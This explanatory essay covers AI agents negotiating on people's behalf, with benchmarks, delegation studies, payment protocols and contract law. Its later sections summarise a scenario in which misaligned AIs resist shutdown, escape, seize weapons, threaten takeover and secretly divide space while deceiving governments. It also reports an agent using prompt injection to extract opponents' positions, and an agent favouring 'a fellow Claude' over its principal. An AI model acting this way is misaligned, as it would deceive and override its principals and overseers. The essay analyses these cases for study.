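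The blog post *LLMs better sellers than buyers* reports how models ranked on a separate benchmark of more than 110 negotiation tasks, with goods such as used cars and luxury watches. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score and reached agreement fastest, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. All three closed every deal. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller Meta model, ran out of time in nearly half of its negotiations.

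In *PieArena* (2026), Linjun Zhang of Rutgers, Daylian Cain of Yale and others concluded that leading models negotiate at the level of MBA students. They compared more than 25,000 negotiations by language-model agents with 167 sessions they collected at an elite business school. The models play against each other, so the test is harder to outgrow than a fixed exam because the opponents improve too.

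In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year and bargained with its suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 captured 81 per cent of the available bargaining range and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 60 per cent. Every model reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of the talks it finished with honest suppliers, so the models differed mainly in the prices they paid. The type of supplier changed the average result by only about 5 percentage points.

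However, a firm couldn't safely choose its agent from the overall ranking, because a model's rank could change by as many as 13 places depending on the type of supplier it faced. Among honest suppliers, the toughest made up 11 per cent of the group but received only 4.8 per cent of the money that the agents spent with it. This fits the tournament's finding that hard bargainers get better terms but fewer deals.

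Stronger models may also create value that weaker ones miss. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) used fixed prompts to compare models bargaining with each other over supply contracts. More capable models realised more of the possible gains and signed fewer contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Avoiding such a contract differs from gaining the extra $2.68 in the office market, because it can help one side without reducing what the other would get from a fair bargain.

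However, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results. Size is only a rough measure of capability, and a large model without good training may bargain badly, so this doesn't directly contradict the other studies. But it suggests that a principal can't pick the better negotiator just by choosing the bigger model.

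In the same paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o closed a larger share of deals with other GPT models than with models from other developers in four of five simulated markets, a result that matters more for independently developed agents. Anthropic's office market may have benefited from the same effect. When one employee's agent asked to buy the ping-pong balls as a present for itself, the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude", although it was supposed to represent the seller. An agent that gives better terms to models like itself would be easy to exploit if any buyer could claim to be one.

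All of these comparisons across developers use invented goods and programmed preferences, so researchers can calculate exactly how well each agent did. But the comparisons can't show whether a real person would be disappointed by a purchase or already owned the item. Anthropic's two experiments used real people and real belongings, but agents from only one company. No study here combines real people with agents from competing developers.

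### When the gap costs more than a few dollars

The largest general model may not be the best negotiator. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that its developers trained specifically to bargain as a buyer. Against a seller instructed not to yield, it closed 40 per cent of deals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, even with extended reasoning, closed less than 7 per cent, and an open model with about a trillion parameters did no better. A company that negotiates thousands of contracts could afford such training, but a person selling a bike would probably use whatever general assistant they already had.

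Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a study in which sellers with weaker agents earned up to 14 per cent less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents. A small supplier that bargains with a large retailer's agent all year could go out of business if it lost that much.

In another case from that study, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought it, $400 over budget. A spending limit in ordinary code would have blocked that purchase, but it would not have helped the owner of the folding bike, whose Haiku agent followed its instructions and sold the bike for $27 less than Opus did.

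## What people keep when an agent negotiates for them

The employees in Anthropic's office market left every decision to their agents once trading began, but a principal can keep more control. An agent might only suggest offers, or it might negotiate the deal and leave the principal to sign it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice affects the result.

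### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

In the game, three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ann and 90 cents to Ben. If Ann gives Ben a blue chip for a green one, she gains 30 cents and he gains 40. On each turn, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the game picks one of them at random. The game ends after nine turns.

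The results come from 243 people, who played three games each in groups of three. In one game, an adviser suggested a move, which they could change before submitting. In another, a coach commented on a move they had drafted. In the third, a delegate made the move for them and gave them no veto. They could ignore the help on any turn. The adviser, coach and delegate all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

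| Form of help | Change in the group's gains | *p*-value | *p*-value after correction | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 points | 0.89 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 0.51 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 0.03 | 0.10 | 19% |

The changes are in percentage points of the most a group could have gained. The baseline is an earlier study in which people played without AI and captured 54 per cent of that maximum. Only the delegate made a noticeable difference, and even that result is uncertain. Making three comparisons increases the likelihood of a chance finding, and the delegate's effect is no longer statistically significant after a correction for this.

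Players nevertheless preferred the adviser by a wide margin, and 21 per cent wanted no AI. One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control". The researchers hadn't told the players how well the AI bargained, so some might have chosen differently if they had known.

Zhu and colleagues think players weakened the AI's advice by filtering it. Players altered 29 per cent of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30 per cent of the coach's users changed an offer after reading its comments.

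This explains only part of the gap. Offers made with the adviser's help led to 158 trades with an average joint gain of 3.20, and the delegate's offers did hardly better, with 160 trades averaging 3.29. The difference was larger for offers that players made without help, which led to trades averaging 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the adviser games.

The delegate may have improved the whole market by making good offers that others learned from. Players who never used it to make an offer earned 22 per cent more than players in the earlier study, and slightly more than the delegate's users did, so the delegate doesn't seem to have exploited them. But these players had chosen to bargain for themselves and may simply have been good at it, although players who ignored the adviser showed no such gain. Players also couldn't tell which offers came from an AI, and might respond more warily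 if they could.

The experiment also favoured delegation in two ways. The AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider the adviser's suggestions. And the game gave the AI the exact value of each chip to its principal. A person buying a sofa has information about their taste and living room that an agent lacks, so their changes could easily improve its suggestions.

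### How people and models bargain

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier games, which 216 people played without AI help. The researchers then repeated the games with groups of language models and with groups of programs written specially for the game. In the version with three colours, people captured 59 per cent of the possible gains and OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 62 per cent. The special programs captured up to 80 per cent across the different versions.

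People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The models offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other models usually accepted. The special programs asked for more than they offered and gained the most, even though other players often refused.

An agent that agrees too readily can lose out even when nobody takes advantage of it. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by giving away nine of its ten red chips, then couldn't accept an offer worth $2.00 on the next turn. GPT-4o often committed its chips early and missed better trades this way.

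Each group contained only one type of player, and each group of AI players used a single developer's model, so the study can't show how much a hard bargainer would take from a generous model. The models also date from 2024. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a 2026 study by Kirshner and colleagues in which models were still more eager than people to reach agreement. This made the bargaining more efficient but may have made the results less equal.

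Someone who delegates bargaining to an agent also delegates judging what is fair. An even swap may waste some value, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it can also signal trustworthiness and help a relationship last. Nine turns with strangers are too few for these benefits to outweigh the lost value.

### Ways to bind an agent

A principal can set limits without taking part in the bargaining. The simplest is a spending limit, which would have stopped the agent that paid $900 for an iPhone.

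A reserve price, the worst price the principal would accept, is harder to use because it works best if the other side doesn't know it. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers that ran on three small OpenAI models often revealed their reserve prices early, against their instructions. A principal could keep the figure out of the agent's instructions and have separate code reject any deal below it. Even then, a patient buyer could find the limit by gradually raising its offer until a deal went through.

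The principal can also insist on approving a deal before it becomes final, or keep a right to cancel it afterwards. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. But a right to cancel protects one side by making its promise less dependable. If firm A can withdraw from the cluster timetable until the night before, firm B can't safely turn down other offers of computing time. Such rights therefore suit a shop with many customers better than two firms that each need a reliable commitment.

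### One purchase from start to finish

All of these limits are more useful if the other side can check them. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as an extension to A2A and other standards. Under it, a user signs limits in a form that shops and payment companies can verify. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a pair of gold sneakers. The purchase runs roughly as follows:

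1. The buyer asks for the sneakers and doesn't want to wait around. The agent drafts the limits: this model in this size, from this shop, for no more than $200, within the next hour.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, not a language model, shows the buyer these limits. The buyer signs them, for example with a fingerprint, and leaves.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs it at $199. This commits the shop to supplying the sneakers at that price.
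4. The agent signs the purchase with its own key and attaches the buyer's signed limits. The company that holds the buyer's card details checks the price and the shop's identity, then releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop checks the basket against the limits, and its payment processor checks the payment. Each returns a signed receipt.

If the price were $205, the card company would refuse to pay. If the shop couldn't tell whether its sneakers met the buyer's conditions, it could ask the buyer to confirm. For regular purchases, the buyer can also set a total budget and a maximum number of payments.

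AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and require ordinary code to make the checks. This limits the worst result but doesn't make the agent a good negotiator. The agent breaks no rule if it agrees to $199 when the shop would have taken $150.

A seller would also like to know the $200 limit. AP2 sends the item limits to the shop and the price limit to the payment companies. A shop that processes its own payments could see both, though only after signing its price. It could still remember the price limit for the buyer's next visit.

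AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, does not cover how one shopping agent could pass its authority to another or how to resolve a dispute. According to Lumar (2026), a website-analysis company, AP2 was still in early pilots in late July, with no verified outside use in a live business.

### When approval becomes a formality

AP2 also has a mode in which the buyer approves the final basket. This works well for a pair of sneakers, but less well for another example in the documentation, in which the agent should buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. The tickets may sell out while the buyer is reading the details.

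A different problem arises when agents propose more deals than a person can check. If a purchasing manager's agents propose 500 deals a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take almost 17 hours. A manager with only two hours would have about 14 seconds per deal, which is enough to glance at the price but not to read the terms. The manager would approve every deal but have little control over them, and a complete log would add little control if the manager couldn't read it all.

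Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which a deal goes ahead unless the principal objects within a set time. This avoids a delay when the principal is busy, but the principal still has just as much to read. If the principal doesn't object, nobody can tell whether they agreed to the deal or never looked at it.

Competition could also make it harder for people to keep approving deals themselves. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reports that Mastercard launched a service in June that lets agents complete transactions with each other. If most firms let their agents close deals immediately, a firm that checks each one first may miss the best offers.

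### Whom the deal binds

If an agent buys sneakers for someone, that person normally has to pay for them. The clearest international rule is in UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in July 2024. The commission intended it to cover contracts made with AI as well as deals between machines, according to the UN Information Service (2024). A model law is a template, so it has no force until a country enacts it.

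Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated system's action is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person can't escape responsibility only because the outcome was unexpected. So if firm A's agent accepts 40 per cent of the cluster, the deal binds firm A, not the agent or the company that built it.

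Software was making contracts before language models existed, and some national laws have covered such contracts for decades. Under Canada's Uniform Electronic Commerce Act of 1999, for example, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no person reviews what they do. Every province and territory except Quebec has adopted a version of the Act, according to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw.

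### When an agent errs or someone misleads it

The Canadian Act also lets a person escape a contract if they made a serious error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, the agent gave them no chance to correct it, and they report it promptly. The rule doesn't help a person whose own agent made the error.

The Model Law goes further in Article 8, on unexpected actions. Broadly, the other party can't rely on an agent's action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. If an agent sells a $1,000 phone for $1, the buyer should realise something has gone wrong. If it sells the phone for $800 when its user wanted $900, the buyer has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the user has to honour the sale.

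Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a harder case. A person asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The person may have given the agent access to the shop weeks earlier, in which case the retailer receives valid permission but never sees the new instruction.

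It isn't obvious how Article 7 would apply here. The buyer could argue that they used the agent to search for shirts, not to buy them, so they did not use it "for that purpose". The retailer could reply that it had no way to know this. The buyer might then try to recover the money from the agent's provider, but success would depend on their contract and on consumer law. Under AP2, the retailer would have had to see a signed authorisation to buy, so the mistake would have been much easier to stop.

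An agent can also make a bad deal because the other side tricked it. In the negotiation tournament described earlier, an agent called Inject+Voss used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their private positions, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). If a shop's agent did this to a customer's agent, Article 7 would treat the trick as the shop's own action. But the article leaves the legal consequences to other laws. Fraud usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and the shop might truthfully say that nobody there told its agent to cheat.

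Better records would at least show what happened. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require certain agents to act under limited, revocable authority and to record their actions as they happen. Fortune points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require different companies' records to fit together, which was the main problem in the shirt case.

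### What companies let software decide

PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate more supplier contracts than any human team could manage. The terms are binding, so the agents commit the companies to deals as well as making offers. The companies presumably still choose which suppliers the agents negotiate with and what range of terms to allow, but PYMNTS says that rules on the agents' authority still lag behind their use.

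Approving each deal would defeat the purpose of automating the negotiation, so people have to rely mainly on the limits they set for the agent. A spending limit takes one line of code, but some other terms are harder to limit. A rule against unreasonable penalties for late delivery, for example, requires a person or a model to judge what is reasonable.

### How to treat the other side

A limit on the principal's losses does not protect the other party, such as a supplier or a person selling a second-hand bike. Loupia (2026) reported in October, in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. The company wanted to understand this before sending its own agents into such negotiations.

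Lawyers are a sensible model for negotiating agents because they have to serve their clients while following rules that protect other people. A lawyer may refuse to reveal the lowest price a client will accept, but generally may not lie about important facts. Clients know that the other side's lawyer has similar duties. Agents from different developers have no common professional rules, so an agent that treats the other side fairly could lose money to one that doesn't.

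If the developer sets the standard for how agents bargain, millions of principals will bargain in a way that none of them chose, but if each principal sets it, some will ask for an agent that bluffs and bullies. A reasonable compromise is to let each principal choose how hard their agent bargains but ban deception for everyone. That requires a rule that applies to every developer, not just a promise from one of them.

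### Setting the rules in advance

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, proposes shaping the whole market before the agents start trading. It argues that people will often be unable to supervise agents in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. As a warning, it cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

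"Virtual Agent Economies" predicts that agents will negotiate with each other faster and more often, as trading programs already do. The most capable agents would then have more chances to gain from their advantage, which could widen inequality. The paper considers remedies such as auctions that allocate resources fairly and a separate currency for agents that could keep a crash from spreading to the rest of the economy.

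In one example, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One person's agent can give way in return for a payment and spend it on something that person cares about more. Suppose the place is worth 20 more than the next-best option to A and 60 more to B. A coin toss would be worth 10 to A and 30 to B on average. If B gets the place and pays A 20, A ends up with 20 and B with 40, so both do better than with a coin toss. Neither person has to approve the deal for it to serve them well, provided the agents know these values.

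That condition limits how far market rules can replace approval. Code can check every deal against a budget more reliably than a tired manager can. An auction can also prevent some unfair bargains, although equal access to it doesn't help much if one side can spend far more. But an agent can follow every market rule and still buy a snowboard its principal already owns. Only the principal can catch that mistake, either when asked to approve the purchase or by returning the board afterwards.

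Someone also has to write the rules, and a platform that earns a fee on every sale might prefer rules that produce many sales, whether or not the sales are good ones. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single actor controls how closely agent markets connect to the human economy, so separating the two is a collective action problem. A developer that was alone in imposing strict rules could lose customers to one that didn't.

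Rules set in advance can still make approval more meaningful by specifying which deals need it. Suppose the manager with 500 deals a day has to approve only those that cost more than $10,000 or can't be cancelled, and that leaves five. In two hours, the manager can then spend 24 minutes on each. An agent could get around the threshold by splitting a $12,000 order into two, so the threshold should apply to the total the firm has agreed to spend with the same supplier, as AP2's running budget does for repeated payments.

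## A scenario in which three AIs divide space

Spending limits and market rules protect people only while people can still enforce them. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) describes a scenario in which AIs have become too powerful for people to restrain. Three of them agree to divide the universe, then design a fourth to enforce the agreement. Steven Veld wrote the scenario during a fellowship with the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed forecasts about AI.

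The story is a thought experiment, not evidence that AIs would behave this way. Veld wrote that the events are the ones he considers most likely, but a long chain of reasonable guesses can still end up far from the truth. Most of the story is set in 2027. When the group published its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in 2025, it considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI, but its median forecast is different. Veld thinks much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035. The scenario is useful here because it follows one bargain from the first threat to the final enforcement, so readers can compare each step with the theory.

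### Three AIs and what they want

| AI | Developer | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Elara-3 | Elaris Labs (United States) | To serve the United States and its allies |
| Agent-4 | OpenBrain (United States) | To pursue its own goals, against its developer's wishes |
| Deep-2 | DeepCent (China) | To pursue its own goals while appearing loyal to China |

Agent-4 and Deep-2 are misaligned, meaning their goals are not the ones their developers intended. When evidence of this emerges, the US president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. By then Agent-4 has deliberately let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which has allied with DeepCent's AI. Agent-4 later escapes to servers around the world and releases itself to the public. More than a dozen countries, including Russia and India, start using it. It gains control of weapons in many of those countries and helps terrorist groups make dangerous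 viruses. Deep-2 has meanwhile gained control of much of China's military technology.

These two AIs were not developed fully independently. DeepCent built its AI from a stolen copy of Agent-2, one of Agent-4's predecessors, and Agent-4 later helped improve it. Only Elara-3 comes from a separate line of models. A shared origin might help the two allies predict each other, as it did for the copies of Claude in Anthropic's experiments, though the scenario doesn't cover this.

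In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Agent-4 and Deep-2 hope for a war that would leave humanity too weak to resist them. But the United States retaliates only against Iran's drones, so the two AIs secretly contact Elara-3. They threaten to use all their weapons in an attempt to take over, and offer a deal as an alternative.

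### Why the weaker side gets three quarters

Under the deal, Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space and Agent-4 gets 25 per cent. Elara-3 manages the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies, and its side also keeps Earth. This is a domain partition, like the one between the sellers of tea and coffee. Agent-4 and Deep-2 give up Earth easily because they care little about it. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's government, which is far stronger than any country that hosts Agent-4.

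Elara-3's side would probably win a war, yet it accepts the smaller share. Veld gives two reasons. Elara-3 hates the death and destruction a war would cause, and it is risk-averse, so it prefers a certain but smaller share to a gamble on everything. Its rivals are much more willing to gamble because they expect the United States to make them irrelevant if they do nothing, and they value the whole universe so highly that even a small chance of winning it justifies the risk of destruction.

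The scenario doesn't derive the shares, but Fearon's model shows how much Elara-3 would have to dislike war to accept its share. Shortly before the talks, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at 10 per cent. If all of space is worth 1 and they ignore the costs of fighting, a war is worth 0.1 to them. Elara-3 would win the other 90 per cent of the time, so if it cared only about space, it would reject any share below 0.9. It will accept 0.25 only if it considers the expected harm from a war at least as bad as losing 0.65 of space.

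Nash's rule would require an even stronger dislike of the war. If both sides value space in proportion to its amount, the rule gives them equal gains. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain 0.65 from the deal, so Elara-3 must gain 0.65 too, which means it must consider the war 1.3 times as bad as losing all of space. That is possible for an AI that represents people who all live on Earth.

Risk aversion could produce the same result even if a war killed nobody. If Elara-3 valued a quarter of space more than 90 per cent as much as the whole, it would prefer a certain quarter to a 90 per cent chance of everything. Many people might share this preference, since even a quarter is far more than humanity could use for a very long time.

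This implies, uncomfortably for developers, that an AI's rivals can demand more in return for peace if they know it hates harm. Veld similarly lists a willingness to cause harm among the advantages of misaligned AIs. The scenario skips the problem of incompatible demands that DiGiovanni describes. In the story the three AIs simply agree, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 might have committed to demanding 90 per cent, and Elara-3 to giving up no more than half.

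### What could have led to war

Both of Fearon's explanations for war apply here. The first is private information. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to convince Elara-3 that their hidden weapons exist without helping it destroy them, much as Japan could not safely explain its war plans to Russia.

A reader raised this problem on the AI Futures Project blog. Veld replied that, without a deal, the two AIs would attack immediately, so Elara-3 would have little time to use what it had learned. That explains why they could risk revealing their weapons, but not how they would prove that the weapons work, since a bluffer could send the same message. In the story, Elara-3 already suspects the truth, which makes it easier to convince.

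The second explanation is that the AIs can't commit to a deal, in this case because power is shifting. The United States has far more computing power than its rivals, so Elara-3 will soon be much stronger than Agent-4 or Deep-2. They are in the same position as firm B, which fought over the cluster because A's developer was about to release a better model. Elara-3 can promise them three quarters of space, but it could break that promise once it is much stronger. Elara-3's side also worries that Agent-4 could use a truce to stockpile viruses and then strike first.

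### From mutual dependence to a jointly built enforcer

Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI at first cooperate because they depend on each other. In October they form a kind of merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs working together throughout DeepCent. Each would like to cooperate while that is useful and then seize power alone, but neither is ever strong enough.

Another reader asked why Agent-4, which was far more capable at that point, didn't take over the partnership. Veld answered that DeepCent's staff trusted their own AI more and would probably have shut Agent-4 down if their AI had asked them to. He conceded that a slower merger would have been more rational and that he wasn't sure how the game theory would work out.

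Elara-3 may soon be able to defeat the others without help, so mutual dependence can't hold it to the deal. The deal therefore has to stop the AI race. The three AIs persuade their governments to sign an arms-control treaty, which takes effect at the start of 2028. Countries switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can use those chips to train a stronger AI. Inspectors from several countries watch the sites, and governments use mass surveillance to look for hidden data centres and biological weapons.

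These methods are crude, but an inspector can see whether a cable is cut without understanding how any of the AIs think. The shutdown also throws the economy into disarray, even though only 13 per cent of AI computing power had been serving outside users and as much of that as possible is kept running.

Cheating also remains possible. Intelligence agencies hope to keep hidden computing power below 5 per cent of the world total, but that could still be almost half as much as the 10 per cent left running legally, and the hidden machines' cables would be intact. A party that controlled most of these machines might keep improving its AI while the others made no progress.

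Later, countries fit their servers with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors check whether anyone is training an AI. The countries can then reconnect the cables. Veld notes that these measures work in the story only because people had invested in them beforehand.

The permanent solution is Consensus-1, a new AI that the three AIs design together. It enforces both the public treaty and the secret division of space. It runs on treaty-compliant chips, which can't run any other AI, and factories need nearly a year to make enough of them. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 controls most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban. Veld compares the arrangement to people accepting a government strong enough to stop their neighbours from robbing them.

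*AI 2027* explains how replacing the chips gradually can deter cheating. A side that breaks the deal when 30 per cent of its infrastructure runs the new AI has to fight that 30 per cent as well as all of the other side's infrastructure. If only 5 per cent has changed over, it faces much less resistance at home. Inspection therefore matters most in the first few months, although the parties can reduce the danger of early cheating by replacing the most important chips first.

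### The same enforcer in *AI 2027*

Consensus-1 first appeared in *AI 2027*, which has two endings. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with safer models. One of these, Safer-4, makes a deal with the misaligned Chinese AI, DeepCent-2. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 then makes a deal with DeepCent-2.

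| | 2026 scenario | *AI 2027*, slowdown | *AI 2027*, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to the deal | Elara-3, Agent-4, Deep-2 | Safer-4, DeepCent-2 | Agent-5, DeepCent-2 |
| Parties that serve any humans | Elara-3 | Safer-4 | None |
| Humans who know the real terms | US leaders | US leaders | Nobody |
| What humans end up with | Earth and a quarter of space | Earth and most of space | Nothing |

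In the slowdown ending, the two AIs divide space roughly according to their power, so Safer-4 gets most of it. DeepCent-2 will even let Safer-4 overthrow China's government in return for a few more per cent of space. Elara-3 also represents the stronger side, but it gets only a quarter. The main difference is that Elara-3's rivals can credibly threaten to cause mass death. The shares therefore depend heavily on each scenario's assumptions about weapons and attitudes to risk.

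In the race ending, Consensus-1 combines the goals of the two misaligned AIs, although people believe it will serve both America and China. In 2030 it kills almost everyone. A jointly built enforcer can therefore work as its designers intended and still be a disaster for anyone they didn't represent.

Veld writes that he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the two scenarios are not independent examples of it. He first tried an ending without it, then one in which it protected the interests of many countries, but both "ran into various problems". He doesn't know whether those problems reflect something real about such bargains or only the limits of his imagination.

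### What each government knows

Elara-3 reports the entire negotiation to the White House, which decides that the deal is the only way forward despite the risks. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about the arms-control treaty. Those governments know that Consensus-1 will enforce the treaty, but not that it will also give away three quarters of space.

In the US too, only the highest levels of government know about the division of space. The public hears that fears about Agent-4 were exaggerated. America's allies have seats on the committee that oversees US AI development, and part of Elara-3's share is for them, but the story doesn't suggest that they learn the real terms.

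The reader who asked about the hidden weapons also asked why other countries would sign a treaty they had good reason to distrust. Veld answered that their alternatives are war or powerlessness once the United States has superintelligence, and that all three AIs, which are extremely persuasive, urge them to accept. Decades later, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other governments, which realise too late that their own AIs have betrayed them.

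Even the White House has less control than its approval suggests. Elara-3 negotiated the terms before reporting them, and it advises the government on whether to accept them. American leaders can refuse, but they depend on Elara-3 to tell them what would happen if they did. If Elara-3 were misaligned too, its report could be as incomplete as Deep-2's. One critic on the AI Futures Project blog argued that human overseers would lose control even after a successful deal, because they could ratify Consensus-1's decisions but not audit them.

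### Whether rivals could check a jointly built AI

Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* makes the most detailed criticism of the enforcer, in its discussion of the deal between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI. Gatlen asks how the weaker AI could tell whether the stronger one was deceiving it while they built their successor. Just as a buyer who can't judge a used car's condition will offer less for it, the weaker AI would want a better deal to make up for the risk, perhaps one that the stronger AI would refuse.

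Gatlen also doubts that two AIs could combine their goals in a single successor, because an AI's values are spread throughout its network and may be very hard to extract. This is a stronger objection to the race ending than to the 2026 scenario, where Consensus-1 has to enforce a treaty but doesn't have to share its designers' goals. *AI 2027* argues that anyone who can reliably make a superintelligence follow a developer's specification can also make it follow a treaty.

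Even so, all three AIs would have to know how to do this, and each would have to confirm that the others had hidden nothing in the design. Leskelä's worry about rigged surroundings also applies, since a party could tamper with the factories that make Consensus-1's chips without touching Consensus-1 itself. In the story, the AIs are only fairly certain that they have built the division of space into Consensus-1's goals. The pause in AI development should help with Gatlen's main objection, because it stops the gap between the parties from growing while they work.

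Gatlen suggests a simpler bargain, which he calls a kind of "Russian roulette". Suppose that without a deal there is a 50 per cent chance that both AIs are destroyed, a 40 per cent chance that Agent-5 wins and a 10 per cent chance that DeepCent's AI wins. They could instead hold a lottery that gives Agent-5 an 80 per cent chance of winning and DeepCent's AI a 20 per cent chance, and delete the loser. Each would double its chance of winning without having to build a successor. But Gatlen acknowledges that this bargain has its own commitment problem. Each AI would need to be sure that the loser would really be deleted and that the other would not get a chance to strike first, and no stronger third party exists to enforce the result.

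### Whether the deal would last

Consensus-1 solves the problem of shifting power only if it remains stronger than every party that might want to break the deal. During 2028 the parties can check this by counting chips. Checking becomes harder once they leave Earth, because each AI can build new factories in its own part of space, far from any inspector.

The timing also favours Elara-3's side, which gets Earth immediately. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to wait for their shares until space travel is ready. By then they will have given up most of their ability to threaten anyone and will depend entirely on Consensus-1.

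The terms are also vague. Half of space could mean half the volume, half the matter or half the value, and nearby stars are worth more to an AI that wants to start soon. Contracts in CT-Bench named every square, but this agreement leaves its enforcer to settle disputes that may arise over millions of years. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, one reader said that "ownership" becomes "a funny concept" at such scales. Another replied that it would still mean being able to use resources and keep others away, with Consensus-1 acting as the police. If so, the security of every share depends on Consensus-1.

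Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project who helped shape the scenario, likes it overall but finds the sudden upheaval and grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. He still takes the story seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. Those exercises show what players find plausible, which may differ from what governments or AIs would do.

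Other readers doubted that the government would react so competently, or that Elara-3 would turn out so well aligned. Veld agrees that he is more optimistic about alignment than most of the group. The alignment assumption matters because without an aligned party in the negotiations, the deal would look much more like the race ending.

In a note to the scenario, Veld writes that the deal could also plausibly collapse, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would try to take over and a world war would follow. He finds it hard to say which outcome is more likely, and chose the one in which the deal survives largely because it was easier to model.

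## Whether humans could be a party to bargains between more capable AIs

In Veld's scenario, humans get a share of space only because one of the three AIs negotiates for them. Writers on AI disagree about whether people could do better than this or would do far worse. People could have four different roles in such a bargain:

- **Represented.** An AI that serves people's interests negotiates for them.
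- **Informed.** People know the real terms and understand them.
- **Holding a veto.** People can stop the deal before it takes effect.
- **Independent party.** People negotiate for themselves. To do this, they must be able to make promises that the AIs have reason to believe, and to judge the AIs' promises in return.

People can have one role in a bargain without the others. The employees in Anthropic's office market were represented but could not veto deals. A manager who approves 500 deals a day can veto any of them but barely knows their terms.

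### The case for exclusion

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. It describes two AIs that agree on which resources belong to each of them. It argues that if humans could not put up much resistance, the AIs would have no reason to set aside a share for them. In this account, robbing humans would not give an AI a reputation as a thief, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen do not conclude that he will rob his neighbours.

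The AIs would also have ways to trust each other that humans lack. They might read each other's networks to check for dishonesty, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI, as the AIs in Veld's scenario do with Consensus-1. Humans could not propose a trustworthy design of their own or tell an honest proposal from one meant to cheat them.

Perhaps humans could make a deal earlier, while they can still switch the AI off. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the same supplement, considers a laboratory and its AI that both expect a reckless rival to build a superintelligence within two months and destroy them. The AI has a strong reason to offer a share of the future in return for being allowed to grow, and its offer may be sincere. But the humans can't tell whether the AI would keep its commitment once it became far more capable. The AI may not know either, because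 it might later feel no more bound by the commitment than most adults feel by promises they made at the age of four.

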